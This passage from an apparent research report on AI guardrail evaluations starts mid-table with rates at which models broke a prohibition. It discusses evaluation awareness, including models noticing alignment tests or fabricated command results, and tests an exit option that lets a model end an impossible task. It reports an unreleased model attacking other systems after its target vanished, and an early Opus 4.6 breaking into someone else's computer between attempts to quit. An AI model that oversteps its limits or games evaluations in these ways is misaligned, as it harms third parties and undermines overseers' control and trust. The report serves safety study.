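| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
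| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but only Opus 5.5 usually held back because of the rule. If the obstacles were removed, or GPT-5.5 were better at evading them, its score would probably rise. Judging a guardrail by successful attempts would miss this difference.

The improvement in Anthropic's newer models is hard to interpret, because they may behave better or may be better at recognizing when they are being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while its successors did so much more often. The figure for GPT-6 Astra has a different weakness, because in 89% of runs the model correctly wrote that the results of its commands were fabricated.

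These experiments cannot show whether models accept a refusal more readily when it comes with a reason. In the AISI replay, the prohibition came on top of 16 facts that amounted to a reason, and no group of runs received the prohibition alone. Anthropic's banner and operator's note differed in force and in who they came from. A fair test would be to refuse the same action at the same point in a task, with and without an explanation, and count new attempts and workarounds.

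There is better evidence about giving a model a permitted way to stop. The unreleased research model had started attacking other systems after its practice target shut down automatically. Anthropic replayed the incident with one change to the instructions: if the model thought a fault had made the task impossible, it could end the exercise without penalty by giving a valid reason. The model took this option within four turns in every replay that started from the point where it found its target gone. In replays that started later, when it was already debating whether the internet was real, it took the option within ten turns 40% of the time.

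The early version of Opus 4.6 had looked for such an exit on its own. It accidentally made its target unreachable, recognized that the task was impossible, and tried to end it, but the command failed because of another configuration error. It tried to give up seven more times during the run and broke into someone else's computer between attempts.
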